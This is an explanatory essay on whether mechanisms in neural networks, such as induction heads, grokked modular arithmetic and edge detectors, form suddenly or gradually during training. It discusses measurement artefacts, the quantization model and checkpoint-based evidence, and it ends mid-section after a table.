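# Sudden and gradual emergence of learned mechanisms in neural networks

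## What does it mean to say that a mechanism appears suddenly or gradually?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them over thousands or millions of small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. During training, the network develops internal mechanisms, such as units that respond to edges in a photograph or components that retrieve a word from earlier in a text. Some mechanisms develop steadily, while others appear within a short stretch of training, after a long period in which little seems to change.

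Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the mechanisms neural networks learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, observes that most of this work treats a trained network as static. Studying how mechanisms form requires following the same network through training.

"Sudden" and "gradual" describe the curve a researcher gets by plotting a measured quantity against training time. The change counts as sudden if the quantity barely moves for a long time (a plateau) and then most of its total change happens in a short period (a transition). Many papers call this a "phase transition", a term from physics, usually without making any claim about physics. The choice of quantity matters because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an ability can emerge abruptly while the mechanism behind it develops slowly.

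### Training, loss and checkpoints

Training relies on the loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly on the examples. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A token's loss is about 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 0 if the probability was 1.

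Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step it computes the gradient, which records how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Take a toy network with one weight and the loss $(w-3)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 3$. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and the second to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, so progress is fastest at the start, with no initial plateau, and then slows. Real networks have millions or billions of weights that multiply one another's effects, and their curves may not look like this. Each training step also uses a gradient estimated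 from a small random batch of examples. Runs with different random seeds take different paths because they start from different weights or use the examples in a different order.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorizing them, without learning anything general. Suppose the task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. The full table has 12,769 entries, and a researcher can train the network on some of them and hold back the rest as a test. A network that has only memorized the training sums will get those right but fail the test, while one that has learned to add will do well on both. Training and test performance can therefore improve at very different times. Grokking is the extreme case, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data.

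Each training step overwrites a network's weights, so studying how the network developed requires saved copies, called checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023, has 154 checkpoints for each model size, from random initialization to 300 billion tokens of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares a Pythia model with OLMo and OLMoE, whose earliest public checkpoints come after 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, respectively. Any mechanism that formed earlier in those two models is already present in the first public checkpoint.

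That gap can matter even when it is a small share of training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed two Pythia models across seven checkpoints and found that most of the changes it tracked happened in roughly the first 7% of training. Researchers therefore often space their measurements logarithmically, with many early and few late, as Xu did.

### Layers, filters and attention heads

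A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear rule (often, replacing negative values with zero), and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations, and a unit that produces one is called a neuron.

Convolutional networks process images with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps five by five, that the network applies at every position in the image. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half is an edge detector, because its output is large wherever a bright area borders a dark one to its right and near zero where the brightness is uniform.

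Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It keeps a separate list of activations for each token in the text, and its attention heads carry information from one position to another. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and for each position $s$ that it can draw on, a key vector $k_s$. The share of attention that goes from $t$ to $s$ is

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

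where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head then adds up information from all those positions in these proportions and writes the result at position $t$. The whole grid of shares is the head's attention pattern, and a researcher can simply print it and read off where the head draws its information from. Pythia 1B, a small model by current standards, has 128 heads, eight in each of sixteen layers. Between the attention steps, blocks of ordinary neurons transform each position separately.

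### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. The standard examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of individual neurons in image networks that takes most of its examples from a network called InceptionV1. One of that network's early layers contains curve detectors, neurons that fire for curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each detector responds most strongly to a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation responded instead.

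Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because a single neuron can respond to such different things, many researchers look for features in directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, instead of in individual neurons. Barez and colleagues also set a stricter condition, that changing a feature's activation should change the network's behaviour in the corresponding way.

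A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. The curve detectors, for example, draw mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues examined the five-by-five grid of weights that links an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and found that the strong positive weights were arranged in the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore fires when the early ones fire at successive points along a curve. To check their account of such a circuit, the researchers used it to set all the circuit's weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. The best-known circuit in language models contains an induction head, which is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The induction head relies on a second head in an earlier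 layer.

A "mechanism" here is a single feature or a whole circuit that has an identifiable function. The two categories overlap. A curve detector can be described as a feature, in terms of what it responds to, or as the end of a circuit, in terms of how the network computes it. An edge detector in the first layer is simpler because it reads the pixels directly, so the network can learn it without first learning anything else. People who contrast simple features with composed circuits are probably distinguishing them by whether they depend on other learned parts.

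### How researchers follow a mechanism through training

Probing tests whether a feature can be read from a network's activations. The researcher records the activations at a checkpoint, trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them (whether a word is a noun, say), and repeats this at later checkpoints. Rising accuracy shows that the information is becoming available, but not that the network uses it, since later layers may ignore it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising. To guard against this, the researcher can run a control task, which means training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. If the probe scores 90% on nouns and 60% on random labels, the relevant result is the 30-point difference. The network's internal coordinates also shift during training, so a probe fitted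 to one checkpoint does worse on another, and the researcher has to fit a new probe each time or find some way to match the old directions to the new.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a component matters. They remove it, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much performance falls. Xu's method removes a group of attention heads and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. This helps rule out the possibility that removing any group of that size would do as much damage. A clear fall in performance is good evidence that the network depends on the component at that checkpoint. If performance doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence that the network doesn't depend on the component, because another one may do the same job.

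The remaining approach is to look directly at the weights or the attention patterns. Xu fed the three models sequences of random tokens in which a pair appears and its first token later recurs, then measured how much attention each head paid to particular positions, as a ratio to what an even spread would give. Xu assigned a head to a type if this ratio exceeded 30. Heads of one type attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. In Pythia 1B, their number rose gradually. In OLMo 1B, they made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the study. Xu calls this a sharp transition, and it is sharp compared with the rise in Pythia. But the measurements are 147 billion tokens apart, so we can't tell from them whether the change took all of that interval or a small part of it.

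These methods can date nominally the same mechanism to different points in training. A probe may detect a feature well before removing that feature harms the model's performance, and an attention pattern may be in place while the components that use it are still forming.

### The three-row summary

The Bau Lab (2026), David Bau's research group at Northeastern University, includes a table summarizing how different mechanisms emerge on the page for its spring 2026 interpretability course. In substance, the table is as follows.

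| Kind of mechanism | How it arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Gradually | Edge detectors in convolutional networks |
| Composed circuits | In a sudden transition | Induction heads |
| Discovered algorithms | In a sudden transition (grokking) | Modular arithmetic |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats grokking as a transition in training time. It gives syntactic attention as another example. This is a pattern of attention that follows grammatical structure, and it can appear in a short window after a model has learned simpler correlations.

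Some rows have better support than others. The lab cites a 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues for induction heads and a 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues for modular arithmetic, but nothing for edge detectors. Olah and colleagues count edge detectors among the features that researchers broadly agree exist, but that agreement is not evidence about whether they form suddenly or gradually. The problem with the modular arithmetic row is that, further down the same page, the lab describes the circuit for modular addition as forming gradually before test accuracy jumps. If that description is right, "sudden" in this row applies to the test score and perhaps not to the mechanism.

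The lab also suggests that the rows might differ because formation is sudden or gradual "depending on circuit complexity". It offers this only as a hypothesis, and it lists the cause of sharp transitions among the things not yet understood.

The lab also includes "sudden vs gradual = different stability" in a parenthesis among its reasons for studying training. It gives no evidence for this claim and doesn't say which kind of mechanism is more stable or in what sense. Stability could mean at least four things: that a mechanism persists as training continues, recurs when researchers train the network again from another random seed, survives a change in the training data, or keeps working when someone damages part of the network. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a mechanism could appear in every run and still disappear later in each of them. The lab takes the sudden appearance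 of induction heads as a sign that training finds them reliably, but this is relevant only to recurrence across seeds.

There are three things to test. The first is the timing given in each row of the table, which measurements during training can support or contradict. The edge-detector row most needs these measurements. The second is why the timing differs between rows, if it does. Something in gradient descent must explain the difference, and complexity is only one candidate. The third is the stability claim, which needs its own evidence because a curve showing how a mechanism formed doesn't show what happened to it afterwards.

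## How can a sudden change be told from a gradual one?

To check the timing in the Bau Lab's table, we need a rule for calling a change sudden. Looking at a curve isn't enough, because a single training run can produce both sharp and smooth curves, depending on which quantity the researcher plots, how they measure time, and what they average over.

### Relative width

A simple measure of suddenness is the relative width of a change. Let $t_{10}$, $t_{50}$ and $t_{90}$ be the times at which a quantity has gone through 10%, 50% and 90% of its total change. Then

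$$W = \frac{t_{90} - t_{10}}{t_{50}}$$

A small relative width means that most of the change happened in a period that was short compared with the wait before it. A quantity that rises in a straight line from the first step has a relative width of 1.6. The toy network with one weight, which learns fastest at the start, has a relative width of about 3.2. A curve that stays flat for thousands of steps and then rises over 500 steps, with its midpoint at step 10,000, has a relative width of 0.05. Relative width is a convenient measure, not an established standard, and there is no natural cut-off between sudden and gradual.

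The main weakness of relative width, the number of steps a mechanism takes to form divided by the step at which it is half formed, is that it depends on where counting starts. A mechanism that takes 1,000 steps to form has a relative width of 0.5 if it is half formed at step 2,000, but only 0.01 if it is half formed around step 100,000. Late changes therefore tend to look sharp. Counting from a later starting point makes the same change look more gradual. If researchers introduce new data at step 90,000 and the network takes 1,000 steps to learn a skill from it, around step 92,000, the relative width is about 0.01 from the start of training but 0.5 from the arrival of the new data. The second figure is more informative here because the network couldn't have begun learning the skill any earlier. Usually nobody knows when a mechanism could first have begun to form, so it helps to give the width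 in steps as well.

The measure also assumes a single rise that finishes before training does. If a quantity jumps to 80% of its final value at step 1,000 and then rises slowly to 100% over the next 99,000 steps, it reaches 90% only at about step 50,000. Its relative width is therefore close to 50, even though the curve has an obvious jump.

### How the metric can produce a jump

Suppose a language model must produce a ten-token answer, and its chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.95 during training. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right (an exact match) is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

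| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 |

If per-token accuracy rises by 0.05 every 1,000 steps, its relative width is 1.6, the same as for any straight line. The exact-match score has a relative width of about 0.48. It stays close to zero for the first half of the run and makes most of its gains near the end, even though per-token accuracy rises at a constant rate.

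Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made this argument about model size. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which were absent from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues began with a model family whose loss per token falls smoothly as the models get larger. If $p$ is the resulting chance of getting one token right, then for an answer of $K$ tokens

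$$\text{exact match} \approx p^K, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx K(1-p)$$

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) shows that the choice of metric can make a gradual improvement look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets all $L$ tokens of an answer right with probability about $p^L$, and it gets about $L(1-p)$ tokens wrong on average. The average number of wrong tokens falls linearly as $p$ rises, but for long answers the probability of getting every token right stays near zero until $p$ is fairly high. The formula $p^L$ assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. The paper acknowledges that they aren't really, but the formula still gave curves like the published ones.

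They then tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, the models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly as they grew when the answer had four or five digits. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, the improvement with size became smooth. A larger test set also showed that the smaller models were performing above chance. Having too few test questions is a separate problem from the shape of the metric. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

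Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that awards 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The researchers also deliberately created jumps by changing the metric. In a family of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear abruptly.

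The same reasoning applies to training time, because $p^{10}$ has the same shape whatever makes $p$ rise. This reasoning doesn't show that every jump is an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly said that language models might have real emergent abilities.

### Jumps in continuous measures

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that discontinuities remain on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticizes the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Roughly, this score divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. If four models of increasing size achieve 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the score is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is much larger than the others. This criticism is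 fair, but with no models between the third and fourth sizes, we can't tell whether performance jumped or rose gradually between them.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) provides stronger evidence. It reports tests of checkpoints saved during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75. All three measures began to improve once the model's pre-training loss, meaning its loss on general text, had fallen below a certain level.

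Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score. When they switched to it from the multiple-choice grade for the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. The two results are compatible because the tasks and models were different, and together they show that a continuous metric removes some jumps but not others.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jump at the same time, including word length, vocabulary and KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). This agreement makes it less likely that the apparent jump comes from one badly chosen metric. The evidence would be more convincing if the measures were less closely related, since a change in a model's vocabulary will probably change its word lengths too.

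Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, which seems right. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. The best metric depends on the purpose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is about what counts as mastering a task as well as the mathematical form of the metric. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum has no use for nine correct digits, so exact match is a reasonable measure of usefulness, but it is a poor guide to when the mechanism for addition developed.

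### Log axes, loss axes and missing checkpoints

Du and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss rather than training steps, and a change can be much sharper on one of these axes than on the other. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the loss of several Pythia models fell as a power law during training, with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. At an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 5% means training for about 2.8 times as long in total. So an ability that develops while the loss falls by 5% could take almost two-thirds of the training done by that point and still look like a sharp turn on a plot against loss.

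Logarithmic time axes cause a similar problem. Suppose a quantity rises from zero at a constant rate over 100,000 steps. On an ordinary axis, the rise from 10% to 90% of its final value takes up 80% of the plot. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, it takes up only about 19%, squeezed against the right-hand edge after a long flat section. The logarithmic axis also stretches early events. A change that runs from step 10 to step 1,000 covers 40% of the logarithmic plot and looks gradual, but covers only about 1% of the ordinary one. Logarithmic spacing is still useful for finding early events, but it can't settle whether they were sudden.

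Sparse checkpoints make it hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one, whichever axis is used. If a change falls entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints, as in Xu's measurements of OLMo, the gap between them is only an upper limit on how long the change took. A straight line drawn between the two points makes a sudden change look gradual, and a gradual change looks sudden when a wide gap is squeezed into a small part of the plot. Comparisons across model sizes have the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next. During training, the remedy is to save more checkpoints around the transition, which may mean rerunning that part of training.

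### Smooth totals made of sudden steps

A sudden change can also look gradual. A loss averaged over many examples can fall smoothly even when the network learns each skill in a sudden step.

Michaud and colleagues built a theory on this possibility, the quantization model. It assumes that what a network learns comes in discrete units, or "quanta", such as a fact or a simple procedure, and that the network either has a unit or doesn't. It also assumes that the network learns the most useful units first and that the frequency with which examples need each unit follows a power law. The $k$-th unit is needed with probability

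$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Michaud and colleagues showed that if each example depends on one unit, and learning a unit lowers the loss on its examples by a fixed amount, the average loss after $n$ units falls towards its minimum in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$.

As a numerical illustration, let $\alpha = 1$, so the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Suppose the loss on an example is 1 before the network learns that example's unit and 0 afterwards. Suppose also that the time needed to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its frequency, and that the first unit takes 1,000 steps.

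| Unit learned | Share of examples that need it | Step at which it is learned | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.8% | 1,000 | 0.392 |
| 2nd | 15.2% | 4,000 | 0.240 |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 9,000 | 0.173 |
| 5th | 2.4% | 25,000 | 0.110 |
| 10th | 0.6% | 100,000 | 0.058 |

Every entry is an instantaneous jump for the examples it affects. The first few are visible in the average loss, but the tenth lowers it by only 0.006, which ordinary noise between training steps could easily hide.

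Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a 100-bit string is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. A subtask one-tenth as common took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the ten times they had expected from the theory. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies the same problem and describes a separate transition for each subtask as the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of training steps increases.

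It is much less clear that language works this way. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but most tokens improved at several. They suggested that predicting a token of the first kind depends on one unit and that predicting the others depends on many. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp curve can be attributed to one unit and a smooth curve to several. They themselves called the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest" and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops could even be noise, since they had only one training run for each model size. According to Barez and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2024) later followed a million tokens through five training runs and found sudden changes in the loss on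 individual tokens at consistent points across the runs. This partly answers the concern about noise, but for training time instead of model size.

### Splitting the loss to find hidden steps

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps without deciding in advance which skills to track. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and also by direction of movement. A network's weights at any moment are a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights, and each training step moves that point. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ of length one, the change in loss due to movement along $b$ is roughly

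$$\Delta_b L(x) \approx \big(b \cdot \nabla L(x; w_t)\big)\,\big(b \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)\big)$$

The first bracket is the slope of the loss in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.01, the loss on that example falls by 0.02. The researchers added a correction for curvature, chose directions in which the curvature of the loss was greatest, and summed the changes over training. They then grouped examples whose curves had a similar shape.

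The first test of POLCA used a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. One skill this requires is carrying a one from the previous column. Grouping output tokens by their ordinary loss curves didn't isolate carrying, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, one group reached 97%. The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000, but 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after that point, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. In a second small model, trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

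The carrying result is good evidence that a model can learn a distinct skill while its loss curve looks uneventful, but weaker evidence that the learning was sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues located a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. So the 35.5% reflects when these changes happened, not how sharp they were. A step along one direction also may not produce a step in performance, because movement in another direction can cancel it. Many different sums of steps can produce the same smooth curve, so a decomposition needs an outside check, such as the labels for carrying. The method has so far been used only on small models because it needs checkpoints at very short intervals (every 20 training steps in the addition experiment).

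### Averaging over training runs

Averaging over random seeds can also make a sudden jump look gradual, because the skill often appears at different times in different runs. Suppose ten runs each acquire a skill within 100 steps, the first just before step 2,000, the second just before step 3,000, and so on up to step 11,000. The average score reaches 10% of its final value at step 2,000, 50% at step 6,000 and 90% at step 10,000, for a relative width of 1.3. A typical single run has a relative width below 0.02. If a published curve has a wide shaded band around the mean, the gradual rise it shows may therefore not have occurred in any individual network.

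One solution is to align the runs at their own midpoints before averaging. But if the curves are noisy, this can create another artefact, because choosing the steepest moment in each run tends to align random jumps too. It is safer to show the individual curves and repeat the measurement on fresh test examples, since a real jump will still appear and one caused by the choice of test examples probably won't.

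### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a singularity, a point where some quantity or its rate of change becomes discontinuous or infinite. A true singularity occurs only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite magnet, magnetization changes smoothly with temperature, and more steeply in larger magnets. Physicists can test for a transition by measuring systems of increasing size and checking whether the curves sharpen in the expected way, a method called finite-size scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes it among the tools for analysing emergence in deep learning. The test requires networks of several sizes, because a steep curve from one network can't show that the steepness grows with size.

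In the mathematics of systems that change over time, a bifurcation happens when a small change in a setting alters the number or stability of a system's resting points. In the equation $dx/dt = rx - x^3$, $x$ always settles at zero when $r$ is negative. When $r$ becomes positive, zero becomes unstable and two new resting points appear at $\pm\sqrt{r}$. Here $r$ could correspond to a learning rate or a share of the training data, but it isn't training time. A system can change abruptly without a bifurcation. If $dx/dt = x(1-x)$ and $x$ starts just above zero, it stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly toward one, even though the equation doesn't change.

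The loose sense common in papers on training covers any rapid and important change. Kangaslahti and colleagues call the term colloquial, and Barez and colleagues say they apply it broadly to qualitative shifts, without assuming that these are discontinuous. This use is fine as long as nobody draws conclusions from it that hold only for the stricter senses. In particular, a rapid change in the loose sense doesn't imply that any quantity has a critical value.

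### Jumps in behaviour and jumps in internals

A sudden change in behaviour, even a well-measured one, may come from a gradual change in the mechanism behind it. A model answering a multiple-choice question picks the option with the highest score. If the correct option's score starts just below its nearest rival's and rises steadily, the answer switches from wrong to right when it overtakes the rival, without any sudden change inside the network. Grokking may be a larger example of this, because researchers have found progress measures that move well before test accuracy does. An abrupt internal change can also precede the change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which syntactic attention formed abruptly, and accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards.

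Internal measurements can also have thresholds built into them, so a sudden change in one doesn't prove that the underlying mechanism changed suddenly. The share of attention that a head gives to a token depends exponentially on the match between query and key. Suppose a head attends to 100 positions, and 99 have a match score of zero while the score of the other rises linearly from 0 to 10. That score has a relative width of 1.6, but the position's share of attention has a relative width of about 0.93. Xu's cut-off for classifying heads adds a second threshold, and the number of heads past it could jump because many drifted across at about the same time.

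### A checklist for claimed transitions

1. Rescore the same outputs with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct token. If the jump disappears, the original metric probably produced it.
2. Make sure the test set is large enough to distinguish a low score from zero.
3. Plot the change against training steps on an ordinary axis. Give its width in steps as well as its relative width, and say where the clock starts.
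4. Count the checkpoints inside the transition. If there are none, the data give only an upper limit on how long it took.
5. Look at individual runs before averaging them, and check that the jump recurs with other seeds and fresh test examples.
6. If the curve is smooth, split it by skill or by type of example before concluding that the learning was gradual. Check any groups that emerge against labels that played no part in finding them.
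7. Measure the behaviour and the mechanism separately, and look for thresholds in both measurements.
8. If the claim is about a phase transition in the physicist's sense, ask for evidence that the change sharpens as the networks get larger.

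## Do edge detectors in convolutional networks form gradually?

The Bau Lab cites no evidence that edge detectors form gradually. Experiments show that the first layers of an image network settle early in training, but most used checkpoints too far apart to show whether those layers settled gradually. The best support for gradual formation comes from a mathematical model, which covers only part of what makes a filter an edge detector.

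### What first-layer filters look like

An untrained filter is random and looks like static. After training on photographs, many first-layer filters have light and dark stripes at a particular angle, often strongest in one part of the grid and fading towards its borders. Some filters detect edges, and others respond to finer stripes or patches of colour.

A striped filter has an orientation and a spatial frequency, which is how quickly it alternates between light and dark. If its large weights sit close together, it is also localized. A random filter contains all frequencies about equally and has no particular orientation or location. Training has to produce all of these properties, and they needn't develop at the same time.

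A network's design also affects the filters it learns. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) examined the first layer of a network by Krizhevsky and colleagues and found very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and applied them at every second pixel instead of every fourth. The new filters were more distinctive, and fewer were "dead".

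### When the first layer settles

Zeiler and Fergus trained their eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs for 70 epochs, or passes through the training images. They displayed a random selection of features from the first five layers at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. For each feature, they found the training image that activated it most strongly and projected that activation back through the network to the pixels to show the pattern responsible. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50.

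Some of the pictures changed abruptly from one epoch to another. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the display method, because a different training image had come to activate the feature most strongly. This can happen even if the feature's responses drift slowly. It shouldn't matter in the first layer, where projecting a single activation back to the pixels reproduces the filter, whichever image caused the activation.

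With pictures, one has to judge by eye when a layer has settled. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a numerical comparison. The method describes each neuron by its responses to a fixed set of images. To compare two versions of a layer, it keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variance in each, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two versions, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear transformation turns one version into the other.

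Raghu and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared each layer's final state with its state at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training. Lower layers generally reached their final state first, although the very top layers didn't fit this pattern. The researchers then tried "Freeze Training", in which they stopped updating the layers one by one, starting with the lowest. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop learning after 10% of training. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

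Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, studied when networks trained from different random seeds develop similar activations. They trained pairs of image networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 or 80 epochs on ImageNet, and compared the two networks in each pair over the first ten epochs. To measure similarity, they found the rotation or reflection that best matched one network's activations to the other's, then calculated the correlation. Most of the eventual similarity was present after one epoch, well before accuracy peaked. Comparing each checkpoint with a fully trained network gave much the same result.

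The earliest layers were an exception. Their activations agreed closely before training, and training changed the agreement little, sometimes lowering it. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an untrained early layer computes an almost linear function of the image, so a simple transformation can match it to another untrained layer. But an untrained network has no edge detectors, so a score that is already high at that point can't be used to determine when they form. The score measures whether two layers preserve similar information about an image, and filters that look like random noise can do that too. SVCCA has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because it allows any linear transformation, not only rotations and reflections. Kapoor and colleagues warn that other metrics might reveal gradual changes that theirs miss.

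The same problem affects their result on unfamiliar images. They took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them, without retraining, on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, images with inverted colours and images with added noise. Early layers of different networks agreed about as well on these as on ordinary photographs, but deeper layers diverged. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers capture features, such as edges and textures, that the alterations barely change. That may be right, but untrained early layers agree as well, so the result may have little to do with edge detectors. The result also doesn't show whether an edge detector would survive further training on different images, because only the test images were changed.

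### Early doesn't mean gradual

A filter that is finished by the end of the first epoch could have improved a little at every step, or stayed random for 3,000 steps and then taken shape within 100. Zeiler and Fergus couldn't have told the difference from their first checkpoint, because they used batches of 128 images, which made one epoch about 10,000 steps. Raghu and colleagues made their first comparison after the start a third of the way through training. Kapoor and colleagues saved their networks once per epoch and acknowledge that they didn't determine when in the first epoch the agreement arose. They mention earlier work in which most of the reorganization happened in the first few hundred steps, but the change could still have been sudden or gradual within those steps.

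Order doesn't settle the matter either. If layers finish from the bottom up, each might still change suddenly when its turn comes.

### A formula for gradual growth

In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) derived a formula for how strongly first-layer filters should respond to coarse and fine patterns as training progresses.

A filter sees one patch of the image at a time. For a 3-by-3 filter on a colour image, a patch is a list of 27 numbers. Principal component analysis finds 27 new directions for describing patches, ordered by how much patches vary along each. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the first components are coarse patterns such as overall brightness, and the later ones are increasingly fine. The energy profile of a set of $K$ filters records how strongly the set responds to each component:

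$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k \cdot u_i)^2$$

Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th filter and $u_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th component. Random filters have a nearly flat profile. In the trained networks that Chowers and Weiss examined, the profile was high for patterns of intermediate fineness and low for the coarsest and finest ones.

Their model is a network with no nonlinear rule. It applies its filters everywhere in the image, averages the results over all positions and adds them up. Only the filters learn. Let $a_i$ be the strength of component $i$ in the average filter, $\lambda_i^2$ the variance of the patches along that component, and $b_i$ the average product of the component and the label. Leaving out constants, one step of gradient descent is

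$$a_i(t+1) = a_i(t) + \eta\,\big(b_i - \lambda_i^2\, a_i(t)\big)$$

The strength stops changing when it reaches $b_i/\lambda_i^2$, and every step closes a fraction $\eta\lambda_i^2$ of the remaining gap. The toy network with one weight behaved the same way. If the strength starts at zero, after $t$ steps it has completed a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t$ of its total change.

| $\eta\lambda_i^2$ | Steps to 10% | Steps to 50% | Steps to 90% | Relative width |
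|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 105 | 693 | 2,301 | 3.2 |

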